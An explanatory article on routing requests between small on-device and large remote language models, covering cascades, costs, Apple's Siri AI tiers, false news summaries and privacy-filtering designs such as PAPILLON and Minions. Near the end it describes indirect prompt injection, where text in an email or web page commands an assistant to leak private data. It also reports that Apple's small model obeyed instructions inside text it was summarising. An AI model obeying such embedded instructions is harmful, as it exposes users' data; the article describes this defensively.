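# Routing requests between small local AI models and large remote ones: the consequences for safety

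## How requests are divided between a small and a large model

Model routing means dividing the requests to an AI product among several language models. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests. The largest have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run in data centres, while a phone has room for a few billion. Products that use both sizes usually pair a small model, often running on the user's device, with a remote large model that is more capable but more expensive. Each level of such a system, together with its model, is called a tier.

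Neither a small local model nor a large remote one is enough alone. In *Large Language Models over Networks*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) list the cases that rule out a purely remote service: drones and field robots lose their connection, control systems cannot wait for a server to respond, rules in healthcare and finance can forbid sending sensitive data off the device, and prices and rate limits constrain heavy users. But the small models that fit on a device still lag on complex tasks. A product that combines the two can be cheap and quick on ordinary requests and strong on hard ones, provided that it can tell which requests are hard. When it treats a hard request as ordinary, the user gets the small model's mistake even though the large model could have given a better answer.

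### Routers and cascades

There are two basic designs, routers and cascades, which *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes by when they decide which model to use. A router picks a model from the request itself, before any answer exists. A cascade runs the small model first, tests its answer, and calls the large model only if the answer looks unreliable. The test is called the deferral rule, and passing the request to the large model is called escalation.

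*Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) illustrates the second design with the question "Who is Buzz Aldrin?" The small model replies that Aldrin is a former astronaut and the second person to walk on the Moon. The user receives this reply because the small model's confidence is high. Confidence is a number taken from the model's output that is meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. If it had been low, the large model would have answered the question from scratch.

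A router has little information about how difficult a request is. Difficulty depends on the request's meaning, and Yuan and colleagues note that surface features such as length correlate only weakly with whether the small model will succeed. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives two examples: "Is this contract valid?" is four words long and may need legal expertise, while extracting every email address from a long document is easy.

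A cascade can examine the small model's actual answer, which helps, but the test may check less than it seems to. Suppose a small model extracts a date, an account number and a total from an invoice. Software can confirm that all three fields are present and that the date is a real date, but a wrong account number would still pass. Elbakoury and colleagues therefore emphasize the false-accept rate, the probability that a wrong answer passes the test. A lax test makes a cascade look very cheap because almost no requests escalate to the large model.

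Some products that switch between tiers have no such test. Google's *Hybrid inference*, a guide for developers of Android apps, describes a mode that runs requests on the device unless the local model is unavailable or does not support them, in which case they go to the cloud. A wrong answer from the local model does not cause a switch. Developers can write their own rules, as the team behind Google's Gboard keyboard did for its proofreading and rewriting tools. The guide suggests basing these rules on network delay, battery level, processor load and the complexity of the request, though only complexity bears on whether the answer will be right.

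### Cost, delay and privacy

Let c_S be the cost of one request on the small model, c_L the cost on the large one, and r the share of requests that escalate. Every request in a cascade pays for the small model, and a share r pays for both:

expected cost per request = c_S + r·c_L

The cascade saves money only while its average cost per request, c_S + r·c_L, is less than c_L, or equivalently while r is below 1 − c_S/c_L. If the small model costs 20% as much as the large one, the saving disappears at r = 0.8, and above that it is cheaper to use the large model alone. A router avoids paying for both models on the same request, so its average cost is (1 − r)·c_S + r·c_L plus the cost of running the router.

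Anthropic's product page for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, at $8 and $40, 80 times as much. With equal token counts, a cascade of the two would be cheaper than using the large model alone until the share of requests passed to the large model, r, reached 98.75%. But equal counts are unlikely, because hard requests tend to be long. Elbakoury and colleagues work through a case with a 25-fold price gap in which 2% of requests go to the large model. If all requests use the same number of tokens, costs fall by a factor of 16.9. If those 2% each use a hundred times as many tokens as the others, costs fall by a factor of 1.46.

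On a phone, c_S is the use of the owner's battery and processor, not a monetary charge. Google lists on-device inference (running the model on the phone itself) as having no inference cost, which is true for the developer.

Delay follows the same pattern as cost. An escalated request must go through the small model and then the large one, so it takes longer than if it had gone to the large model directly. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) studied this delay in coding agents, systems in which a model edits software and runs tests over many steps. Using recorded runs on 466 real software issues, they simulated a cascade that gave a 30-billion-parameter model up to two hours before a 355-billion-parameter model took over. Both models ran on servers. The cascade used 16.4% fewer graphics-processor hours, but the average time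 per task rose from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes. That may be acceptable for work left to run overnight, but not for someone waiting for the result.

The cascade also solved slightly more tasks than the large model alone, 73.4% against 71.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation escalated every task on which the small model's patch failed the benchmark's tests, and those same tests defined success. With such a perfect deferral rule, trying a small model first cannot lower the score. Programmers fixing a newly reported bug seldom have tests that can determine whether a fix is correct.

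Narasimhan and Menon's method shortens the wait by having the large model check the small model's draft as it is written. This uses the large model for every request, so the method doesn't suit users who want their text to stay on the phone.

The third pressure is privacy, because escalating a request from a device sends the user's words to someone else's computer. *HybridFlow* (2025), a design for splitting tasks between device and cloud, assumes that the provider, or anyone with access to its logs, can read the full content of each request it receives. *SWARM-LLM* (2026) measures the exposure as the share of requests whose raw text goes to the cloud. In a plain cascade from device to cloud, this share equals r, the fraction of requests escalated, so the cost, the average delay and the amount of data leaving the device all depend on r.

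Some systems route requests by sensitivity instead of difficulty. *PRISM* (2025) points out that a simple threshold on a risk score can overload the device with harmless requests or send sensitive ones off the device. If a system sends sensitive topics to one model and everything else to another, the choice of model can also give an observer a clue to the topic, even when the traffic is encrypted. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) cites work in which an observer of encrypted traffic identified which model had served a request.

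### A worked example

Suppose the small model answers 900 of 1,000 requests correctly. The large model would correct 80 of the 100 errors but get 10 of the other 900 requests wrong, so on its own it would score 900 + 80 − 10 = 970. The 80 are correctable errors. The remaining 20 are shared failures, which escalation cannot fix because both models get them wrong.

If the system escalates 200 requests at random, they include on average 16 of the correctable errors and 2 requests that the small model answers correctly but the large one doesn't, for a net gain of 14 correct answers. If the system escalates exactly the 80 correctable errors, it scores 980. The costs below assume a cascade in which the small model costs 20% as much as the large one.

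| Policy | Requests sent to the large model | Right answers | Cost, large model alone = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0 | 900 | 20% |
| 200 at random | 200 | 914 | 40% |
| All 100 errors | 100 | 980 | 30% |
| The 80 correctable errors | 80 | 980 | 28% |
| Large model only | 1,000 | 970 | 100% |

The random policy calls the large model more than twice as often as the best policy and gains about a sixth as much, so the value of routing depends on detecting failure. The last row is the fixed-model baseline, which sends every request to the model that does best on average. A good router can beat it because the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. The row with 80 is only an upper limit, because it assumes an oracle router, an imaginary one that always picks the model that will do better on each request.

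The large model answers 97% of all requests correctly but only 80% of those the small model gets wrong, and a cascade that escalates the right requests sends it mostly ones the small model would get wrong. An operator who multiplies the escalated share by the large model's overall accuracy will therefore overestimate how many escalated requests it answers correctly.

Real systems perform between the random row and the oracle row. *Routing Without Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs small models suitable for local use with a large one, DeepSeek-R1, and escalates a fixed 30% of requests. The small model answers the same question under several differently worded instructions, and the less its answers agree, the more likely the request is to be escalated. On a set of mathematics problems, with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B as the small model, 74.1% of answers were correct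 with random escalation and 87.3% with escalation based on agreement. Part of that gap may come from better answers by the small model, since the agreement method returns the most common of its several attempts.

Asking the small model how confident it was did worse, at 80.6%. With another small model, Phi-3-mini, self-reported confidence scored 60.6% on the same problems, just below random escalation at 61.7%.

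A cascade can be less accurate than sending every request to the largest model. *Brick* (2026) tested two established cascade methods on three remote models. The cascades reached 69.4% and 73.4% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the largest model alone.

### Calibration, AUC and distribution shift

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not sufficient for a cascade. A small model that attached 90% confidence to each of the 1,000 answers above would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which to escalate. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a case where the small model is right 90% of the time, the large one is right 99% of the time, and nothing distinguishes one request from another. They calculate that the operator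 must send 88.9% of requests to the large model to reach 98% accuracy. Even if the large model costs 25 times as much, this eliminates almost the whole saving.

Good routing depends on the score putting requests in the right order, which is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that the score marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score that gives every answer 90% confidence has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every confidence value ruins calibration but doesn't change the AUC, and if the operator also halves the threshold, the router escalates the same requests.

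Low confidence is not always a good reason to escalate a request, partly because the large model may get it wrong too. A confidence score can have a high AUC for detecting the small model's errors without showing which of them the large model would correct. If the small model gets 100 answers wrong and the large model would correct 80 of them, the score may identify all 100 without separating those 80 from the other 20.

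Both measures come from a sample of requests, and the requests in use may differ from that sample, which is called distribution shift. Suppose an operator tunes a threshold on everyday questions so that 20% escalate, and then a tax deadline brings in harder ones. If the small model's confidence drops along with its accuracy, r climbs towards the break-even point and the operator's bill rises. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that a cascade can turn into a net loss in this way. If confidence stays high while accuracy drops, r hardly moves and more wrong answers reach users, but the problem doesn't appear on the bill.

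### How a routed system can cause harm

The most obvious harm occurs when the small model gives a wrong answer to a request that the large model would have answered correctly. Quality targets can make this harm look smaller than it is. Elbakoury and colleagues show that if the large model is right 99% of the time, a target of retaining "95% of the large model's quality" allows accuracy to fall to 94.05%, so the error rate can rise from 1% to 5.95%.

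Harmful requests need separate treatment because a request can be both easy and dangerous. A router built to estimate difficulty will tend to send a short, simply worded request for help with a crime to the small model. If that model refuses such requests less reliably, routing weakens the product's safeguards even though neither model has changed, and a test of answer quality may not detect this. Operators can add rules based on risk, such as the overrides Elbakoury and colleagues describe, which send medical, legal, financial and security questions to a stronger model however simple they look. Anthropic does the reverse with many flagged biology and cybersecurity requests, routing them away from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, because the danger there lies in what a strong model could supply.

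Escalation causes harm when it sends out private data, so lowering the threshold to catch more errors increases that harm. If 30 of the 80 correctable errors in the example involve health records that must stay on the phone, the best attainable score drops from 980 to 950, because those 30 users get wrong answers when their data is kept private.

Finally, errors can be concentrated in one kind of request or one group of users. Zhou and colleagues found that the small coding model solved 62% of easy tasks, compared with 77% for the large model, but only 2% of hard tasks, compared with 36%. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a hypothetical small model that is right on 99% of requests but wrong on every question about a certain type of medication interaction. Sending it every request would meet an average target of 99% but fail everyone who asks about that interaction. They think speakers of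 minority languages are especially at risk, because a difficulty estimator trained mostly on the majority language is more likely to misjudge their requests. They propose a minimum quality for each group instead of a single average. This protects only the groups that the operator has defined and measured, and an average within a group can still hide failures.

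## Apple's Siri AI: device, private cloud and Google's data centres

Siri AI is the version of Apple's assistant that the company announced in June 2026 and released with its iOS 27 phone software on September 14. It runs some of its work on the user's device and the rest on remote servers. Apple already divided work this way in 2024, when it had two language models, one with about 3 billion parameters on the device and a larger one on its own servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's new Foundation Models explained*. Apple now has four language models, and the most capable runs in Google's data centres. Apple described the four in a research post in June, along with a fifth model that makes images.

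| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Quality result from Apple's graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | 3 billion | Preferred to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts, against 23.3% for the predecessor |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Devices with more memory | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Dictation preferred to the previous system's, 44.7% to 17.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips, on Apple's servers | Not disclosed | Preferred to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of text prompts, against 8.7% |
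| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Not disclosed | Overall satisfaction with text answers about 10% higher than for AFM 3 Cloud |

Apple developed the whole Apple Foundation Model (AFM) family with Google. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, cites a Bloomberg report that the largest model derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Apple licenses for about $1 billion a year. If that is right, the largest model is about 400 times the size of the smallest.

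### Memory and the stronger local model

A phone's working memory limits the size of the model it can run, because all of the model's parameters normally have to be in memory at once. At four bits per parameter (an illustrative figure, since Apple has not disclosed its own), 20 billion parameters would take up 10 GB. A 12 GB phone would then have 2 GB left for everything else it runs.

AFM 3 Core Advanced avoids this by keeping the full model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and loading only part of it for each request. A small part of the model first processes the prompt and selects a set of "experts", blocks of parameters that suit some inputs better than others. The phone loads these and combines them with a larger group that is always active. It updates the selection only occasionally as the answer grows, because flash is too slow to swap parameters with every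 token. With 4 billion parameters active, the same arithmetic gives 2 GB.

This is a kind of routing inside a single model, but it is unclear how much it depends on the difficulty of the request. Apple writes in one passage that the number of active parameters depends on the request, and in a more detailed one that each use case has a predetermined number. Dictation uses 1 billion, so if the second description is right, a mumbled sentence full of drug names gets the same number as "see you at six".

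In its press release for Siri AI, Apple (2026) lists the devices that can run the stronger local model: the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the M5 version of the Vision Pro headset, and recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory. Siri AI works on many more devices, including phones as old as the iPhone 15 Pro. Those older phones run the 3-billion-parameter model and lack the improved dictation. Apple ties only the new voices and dictation to the stronger model, so older phones may not give worse answers to questions. But dictation happens before any other step, so if the phone transcribes a street number incorrectly, a more capable remote model receives the wrong number.

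Response time is another reason to use the device, since dictated text has to appear as the user speaks. Apple's June announcements contain no response times for any tier, so it is hard to say how much delay sending a request to the server adds.

### One request through the System Orchestrator

In an example from Apple, a user asks Siri to text Mark the address of Annika's party and tell him when they need to leave home to get there on time. A component called the System Orchestrator coordinates the work. According to Sullivan, it manages the flow of data among an index of the user's content, whatever is on the screen, and an "App Toolbox" that carries out actions inside apps.

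Siri has to find the party in the user's messages or email, using an index that runs entirely on the device. A language model then has to pick the right address out of the results, work out a departure time and write the text. The App Toolbox, which also runs on the device, passes the text to the messaging app. Only the middle step needs a strong model. That step probably runs on a server, because Apple plans to pause requests like this one when a user's daily allowance for server-based features runs out.

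Apple has disclosed little about how the system decides that it needs the server. According to Sullivan, Apple says its private cloud takes requests that are too complex for the phone, but Apple doesn't explain in its press release or research post how the software measures complexity. The system could use a trained router, a fixed list of features, or the small model's own judgement. Apple has also not said how often requests leave the device, which requests go to Google's data centres instead of Apple's, or whether the system ever checks a local answer and then sends the request to the server.

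The best clue to how Siri routes requests is an Apple support document about usage limits. Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* quotes the passage that separates "everyday" requests from "advanced" ones. Apple classes asking Siri to text Mark that the party is at 123 Main Street as everyday, and asking it to text him the address and departure time as advanced. Both requests are short and end in a text, but the first already contains everything Siri needs, while the second requires a search and a calculation. Siri therefore seems to use a router that sorts requests by the work they involve, rather than a cascade. But this is an inference from a handful of examples, which Apple may have written to explain pricing rather than how the system works.

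If the system works this way, it has no obvious means of noticing a wrong answer. If Annika moved the party and sent a second message with the new address, Siri might find the first message and draft a well-written text with the old address. The address exists and the departure time is correct for it, so software that checks only the form of the answer would pass it. Sullivan describes a demonstration in which Siri drafted a party invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat, which gives the user a chance to review it. But to catch the wrong address, the user would have to read the original messages, which Siri was supposed to do for them.

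### Private Cloud Compute

Apple promises that its server system, Private Cloud Compute, does not store personal data from a request or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this.

With an ordinary privacy policy, users have to trust the company. Apple's design, which it published in 2024, is meant to replace some of that trust with technical checks. The phone encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it, and it accepts only servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log. The server deletes the data after replying. Researchers can examine the published software for ways around these rules, though few customers ever will. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Sullivan that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing specifications and giving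 researchers access "at least facilitates external validation".

To run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, and it says the guarantees are the same. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reports a further assurance that Google cannot train its models on the data. Sullivan judged in June that these promises rested largely on Apple's word until the company opened the arrangement with Google to the same outside inspection. The requests that needed the most capable model therefore went to the part of the system with the least outside checking.

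### Usage limits since the release

Apple pays for the servers, and the main change since the June announcement is that it has begun to explain how it will limit their use. Four days before the release, MacTech's *There will be a daily usage limit for Siri AI* (2026) quoted Apple's notice that features relying on server models, including Siri AI, were subject to daily limits, with expanded access to come for a fee. Apple said on a support page from the same month that the limits could vary with the complexity of the request and the demand on the system, so a user's access to the large model can depend partly on how many other people are using it.

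Details of the limits came in November. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) reproduces Apple's table, which ties the limits to its paid storage plans from the 27.3 software release onwards. Free users and those on the cheapest paid plan get a "standard" limit for each device. A 2-terabyte plan raises it to up to 5 times the standard, and a 12-terabyte plan to up to 20 times. Neither group on the standard limit can use AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Shortcuts, the app for building automations. AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) adds that in some countries Apple won't let users pay to raise the limit, but gives no reason.

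Apple calls the standard limit "generous" but gives no number. Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) repeats a leaker's claim that each iPhone gets 20 tokens a day, where a token is a unit of allowance and one request can use two. Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*, reports a fall from 320 requests to 20 for free users. If the limit is 20 tokens and some requests use two, someone who makes only two-token requests would have ten a day.

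How Apple handles requests past the limit matters more for safety than the size of the limit. Apple says it will notify the user and pause advanced requests until the limit resets or the user upgrades, while everyday requests continue. The user who wants Annika's address gets no answer, which is annoying but unlikely to mislead them. If Apple instead silently passed these requests to the 3-billion-parameter model, users would still get answers, but some would be worse. The published policy avoids this, provided the system sorts requests correctly. If it mistakes an advanced request for an everyday one, the user may still get a poor local answer, whatever their plan.

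### What Apple publishes about quality and safety

The preference rates in the table measure progress from one year to the next. Excluding ties, graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its predecessor about 66% of the time and AFM 3 Cloud to its predecessor about 88% of the time. Neither rate measures how much a user loses when a request stays on the phone, because the table doesn't compare the phone model with the server model on the same prompts. To estimate the share of correctable errors, Apple would have to run both models on the same requests.

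The post compares only the top two tiers with each other. AFM 3 Cloud Pro improves on AFM 3 Cloud by about 10% for text and 14% for both image understanding and mathematics. These are relative gains, and Apple doesn't give the baselines, so a 10% gain could mean a rise from 50% satisfaction to 55%, or from 80% to 88%. Apple's graders also assess truthfulness, but the post gives no separate score for it.

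The quality of the model that receives an escalated request limits how much escalation can help. Viticci, who writes about Apple products, calls Apple's models "quite bad" compared with the best from other companies. That is an opinion, but the June results provide little evidence against it, because Apple compared its new models only with its own earlier ones.

Apple says less about safety. It mentions training in many languages, language-specific guard models (separate models that classify prompts or answers as harmful or harmless), and tests in which native speakers tried to provoke bad behaviour. It gives no rate of harmful answers for any tier and doesn't say whether the phone and the servers use the same guard models. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a dangerous request is more likely to succeed when the phone handles it.

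Apple has been more open in the past. Its first technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), assessed both helpfulness and unintended harm. Apple tested the device and server models with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Both failed on fewer than one in ten, the device model slightly more often. Those models are now two generations old, but the test shows that Apple can measure harm by tier. For the next generation, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) compares each model with openly available ones of similar size and finds that both match or beat them. This comparison is useful to a developer choosing a 3-billion-parameter model, but it is little help in deciding whether a given request should go to a model of that size.

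Apple published its 2025 report on July 17 (Apple, 2025). For 2026, the company promised a technical report with new evaluations "later this summer", but it does not appear to have published one by early December. In late October, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) summarised everything Apple had disclosed about Core Advanced in three sentences. Apple's licence forbids taking the software apart, so Simon studied the model by recording what a Mac read from storage and how much memory and power it used.

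### The false news summaries

Apple has already had one public failure of a small local model. In late 2024 its phones began summarising stacks of notifications in a line or two. That December the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of its news alerts that falsely stated, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The phones had earlier summarised a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested". In January 2025 a summary named Luke Littler as world darts champion before the final had taken place.

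The device model wrote these summaries. The 2024 report describes how Apple's engineers fitted the model with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained for one task, to summarize emails, messages and notifications. When a text contained a question or an instruction, the small model tended to answer or obey it instead of summarizing. The server model did not, so the engineers used the server model's summaries as training examples to correct the small one. The report describes no step by which a phone could pass a doubtful notification to the server.

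Apple had plausible reasons to leave that step out. Phones receive a huge number of notifications, many of them private messages, and sending them all to a server would be expensive. Sending only the doubtful ones would require some sign of which they were, and these errors gave few signs. Two of the three dropped a qualification, turning a warrant into an arrest and a place in the final into a title. Both read like ordinary news headlines and contained no harmful language for a guard model to flag. It's unclear how many of the errors escalation could have corrected, because the server model's performance on the same alerts is unknown.

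The false summaries harmed people who had little say in the matter. Readers were misled, the BBC appeared to have published something it had not, and Mangione and Littler were the subjects of invented news. In January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics to mark them as machine-written. The suspension was a kind of deferral rule for a whole category of text, in which the fallback was to use no model. Readers lost little, because a news alert is already a summary that an editor has checked. Apple brought news summaries back with iOS 26 that autumn, as an option that users have to switch on. It warns them that a summary may change the meaning of a headline, but leaves them to do the checking.

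None of this gives an error rate. Journalists and readers happened to notice the known cases, and a false summary of a private message would seldom reach the press. The phone writes the summaries locally, so there is also no central record for an auditor to sample. An outside group could still send a large set of test alerts to its own phones and count the mistakes.

### Privacy and competence

One objection to keeping sensitive data on the device is that requests that privacy rules bar from leaving the phone go to the weakest model in the system. A user asking whether a new prescription is safe to take with an old one would get a model with 3 billion parameters, even though a request for a limerick could go to the largest model available. Mistakes are likely to matter more when a request reveals more about the user, so such rules would concentrate errors where they do the most harm.

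A private cloud that outsiders can verify is meant to remove this conflict. If nobody can read or keep the data on the server, sending the prescription question there reveals nothing, and the system can choose a model on ability alone. Apple seems to follow this reasoning with Siri AI. It keeps the index of personal content on the phone, but it describes no rule that keeps a request there because the subject is sensitive. The next section covers another option, which is to remove identifying details before a request leaves the phone.

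The reply is good only as far as the verification goes, and in June the verification was stronger for Apple's own servers than for those in Google's data centres. Private servers also don't help a hospital whose rules forbid patient data from leaving its equipment, or a user with no connection. And they protect the data only from whoever runs them. Sullivan points to indirect prompt injection, in which text inside an email or web page acts as a command to the model reading it. An assistant that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages might be tricked into giving the data away, even if it runs on a perfectly private server. Apple's engineers found a weakness of this kind in their small model in 2024, when it followed instructions in text it was only supposed to summarize. On that evidence the larger model may be safer for reading a stranger's email, which is another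 argument for sending the request out.

Private Cloud Compute was already in service when the false headlines appeared, but Apple still used the small model to write them. A private server makes it acceptable to escalate requests to a larger model, but someone has to pay for that, and the system has to detect which requests need it. Under the limits planned for 27.3, free users who have used up the day's allowance won't be able to send advanced requests to the server.

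## Local models that filter what the remote model sees

A phone can send a whole request to a stronger model in a private cloud if the user trusts the server, and can send less if the user does not. PAPILLON and Minions are two early designs for sending less. In both, a local and a remote model take part in every request, so no router has to choose between them. The local model controls how much of the user's text the remote model receives.

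### Rewriting the request: PAPILLON

Suppose a user asks for a formal email about a job application to WIPRO, a company with an office in Noida. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) handles such a request in three steps. First, a local model writes a new prompt, which asks for a formal email to "the Human Resources department of a company" about a job in operations. Only this prompt leaves the device, and a remote model answers it. Finally, the local model writes the reply that the user sees, using the remote model's answer and the original request, which still names the employer and the city.

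The team tested this on real messages to ChatGPT in which people had given away names, employers and similar details, about three per message. They measured leakage as the share of those details that reached the remote model:

leakage = private details in the outgoing prompt / private details in the original request

Quality is the share of requests on which the final reply is at least as good as ChatGPT's original one. A language model judged both quality and leakage. Most human raters agreed with its leakage scores 86% of the time, but with its quality judgments only 65% to 71% of the time.

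With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, PAPILLON scored 85.5% on quality and leaked 7.5% of the private details. GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2% when it received the full requests and 77.2% when the private details were blanked out. Llama scored 81.5% on its own, so using only the local model worked better than sending the blanked-out requests to the remote one. PAPILLON's 4-point lead over Llama amounts to nine or ten of the 237 test requests, which is a thin margin given how often people disagreed with the judge.

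The lead also depended on using an automatic search to find better instructions for the local model. With the initial instructions, PAPILLON scored 71.8%, almost ten points below Llama alone, and leaked 17.4%. Even the tuned version sometimes departed from the request. When asked to rewrite an email, it once sent the remote model a question about cheap transport.

### Keeping the document on the device: Minions

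The private part of a task is often a long document, such as a patient's record or a company's accounts. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the document on the device and sends the remote model only the question. The remote model then writes a short program that runs on the device, cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. For each of these jobs, the local model returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or abstains if the chunk contains nothing relevant. The device discards the abstentions and sends the remaining results to the remote model, which either answers the question or writes another round of jobs.

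The jobs have to be simple because small models handle complicated instructions badly. In an earlier version, the two models only exchanged messages, and the remote one tended to put several requests in one message. In a separate test, splitting such instructions into single requests raised a small model's score by 56 points.

GPT-4o correctly answered 72.4% of questions about financial reports, health records and scientific papers when it was given the full documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model alone answered 44.4% correctly. Using the two together under the Minions protocol gave 70.9% accuracy at 18% of the cloud cost of GPT-4o alone.

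Narayan and colleagues aimed to cut costs and state that they do not address privacy, so they did not measure leakage. Their system sends the full question and the extracts off the device, and no step removes names from either. Judging by the lower bill, the remote model received much less text, but even a few words can reveal a name and a diagnosis. Some settings that improved accuracy also sent more text to the remote model. For example, splitting the documents into smaller chunks raised accuracy by 11.7 points and multiplied the remote model's input costs by 2.4.

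*PAAC* (2026) adds a privacy filter to a similar division of labour, in which the cloud model plans and the device carries out the plan. The device replaces private details with placeholders before sending anything to the cloud. This makes tasks such as planning a trip harder, because a cloud model that receives a placeholder instead of a city's name cannot use its information about that city. The device therefore needs its own tools for maps and searches.

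### A question about two medicines

In both designs, the small model has the difficult task of recognising which details are private and which ones the answer depends on, and the same detail can be both.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, and her age raises it further. A local model might treat her age and prescription as private and send the remote model only "Can an adult take ibuprofen for knee pain?" The remote model would probably reply that a short course is fine for most adults, which is a reasonable answer to a question that doesn't mention her age or the warfarin.

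The local model still has the original request when it writes the final reply, so it could add a warning. But it would have to recognize the interaction, and a model that could reliably do so would have had little need for the remote model. A cascade's deferral rule would not catch the error either, because nothing in the filtered request would lower the remote model's confidence.

Removing only her age would do less harm, because the remote model would still see both drugs and could warn against combining them, though it might understate the risk. Replacing "78" with "over 75" would keep almost all the useful information. PAPILLON's leakage measure doesn't reflect these differences. If her age and prescription are the private details, the dangerous rewrite leaks 0% and a useful one that mentions warfarin leaks at least 50%.

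In Minions, the same mistake would happen while the local model is reading. Suppose the woman's medical record is on the device and the remote model sends a request for every drug she takes. One page mentions her INR, a blood test used to monitor people on warfarin, but names no drug. The local model abstains on that page, and the device discards the abstention. If no other page names the drug, the remote model receives a list without warfarin and cannot distinguish a record with no blood thinner from one where the local model missed it.

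Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, measured how often rewriting goes wrong in this way. They took questions in the style of medical board exams, marked the facts that decide the answer, and added irrelevant personal details. PAPILLON, with Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o as the remote one, kept 61.7% of the deciding facts and let at least one irrelevant personal detail through in 46.7% of requests. It answered 49.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.7% for Llama alone and 79.5% for GPT-4o when it saw the full questions.

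Rewriters also invent details. Huang and colleagues found that 7.2% of rewrites contained a sensitive detail that did not follow from the original question. In one, about a child who suddenly turned pale, the rewriter added a pet Chihuahua. That detail is harmless, but an invented medical fact may not be. *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replayed real emergency-department visits through several systems, including PAPILLON. For an 81-year-old woman with breathlessness, the local model could not confirm whether she had had an invasive procedure, but it sent the remote model a statement that she had not, and the remote model relied on it. The hospital recorded no procedure for her stay, so the statement may have been true, but the local model had no basis for it.

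Letting the remote model ask questions, such as whether the patient takes anything else, can supply missing facts. When Wang and colleagues allowed this, the questions also drew out private information. A local model told to protect privacy, but with no rewriting step, still revealed a personal detail in 94.3% of visits.

Another option is to ask the user what the local model may reveal. *Controlling What You Share* (2026) describes a local model that follows such instructions, written in plain language. The woman could allow it to mention her prescriptions but not her name. This works only if she knows that her other prescription matters, which is part of what she is asking.

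### What counts as a leak

Huang and colleagues also trained a rewriter, rewarding it for keeping the deciding facts and penalising it for leaking any irrelevant private detail. By their main measure, which looks for the marked details, the rewriter leaked in 4.2% of medical requests and 8% of general ones. They then had a language model also look for other kinds of leak, such as facts a reader could infer and combinations of details that could identify someone. It found at least one leak in 68.4% of the rewrites.

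A person's age, sex and symptoms can together identify them without a name. The usual measure of this risk is k-anonymity, where k is the number of people in some population who match everything disclosed. Wang and colleagues calculated k against a registry of 205,504 emergency patients. With Gemma 4 12B as the local model, what PAPILLON disclosed narrowed the patient to ten or fewer people in 1% of visits. When an attacker linked all of a patient's visits, 8% of patients could be narrowed down this far. With a smaller local model, Granite 4.2 8B, the figures were 42% of visits and 91% of patients. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume the attacker can search the hospital's registry.

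An average leakage rate can also hide rare but severe cases. In *Privacy-R1*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a router that splits a request into sentences and decides which to send out. They compared two penalties for leaks during training. When the penalty was proportional to the share of private details leaked, the router leaked more than 80% of a request's private details in 16.2% of cases. When the penalty was proportional to the square of that share, so that leaking everything was penalised a hundred times as heavily as leaking a tenth, this happened in 1.1% of cases. Quality was almost the same, at 88.1% and 88.4%.

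Tuning a system on one measure can make another worse. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) retuned PAPILLON to improve its answers and raise an estimate of k, but did not tune it to limit the leakage of explicit details such as names. That leakage rose for four of the six local models they tried, including Qwen-2.5-7B, where it rose from 35.1% to 66.5%.

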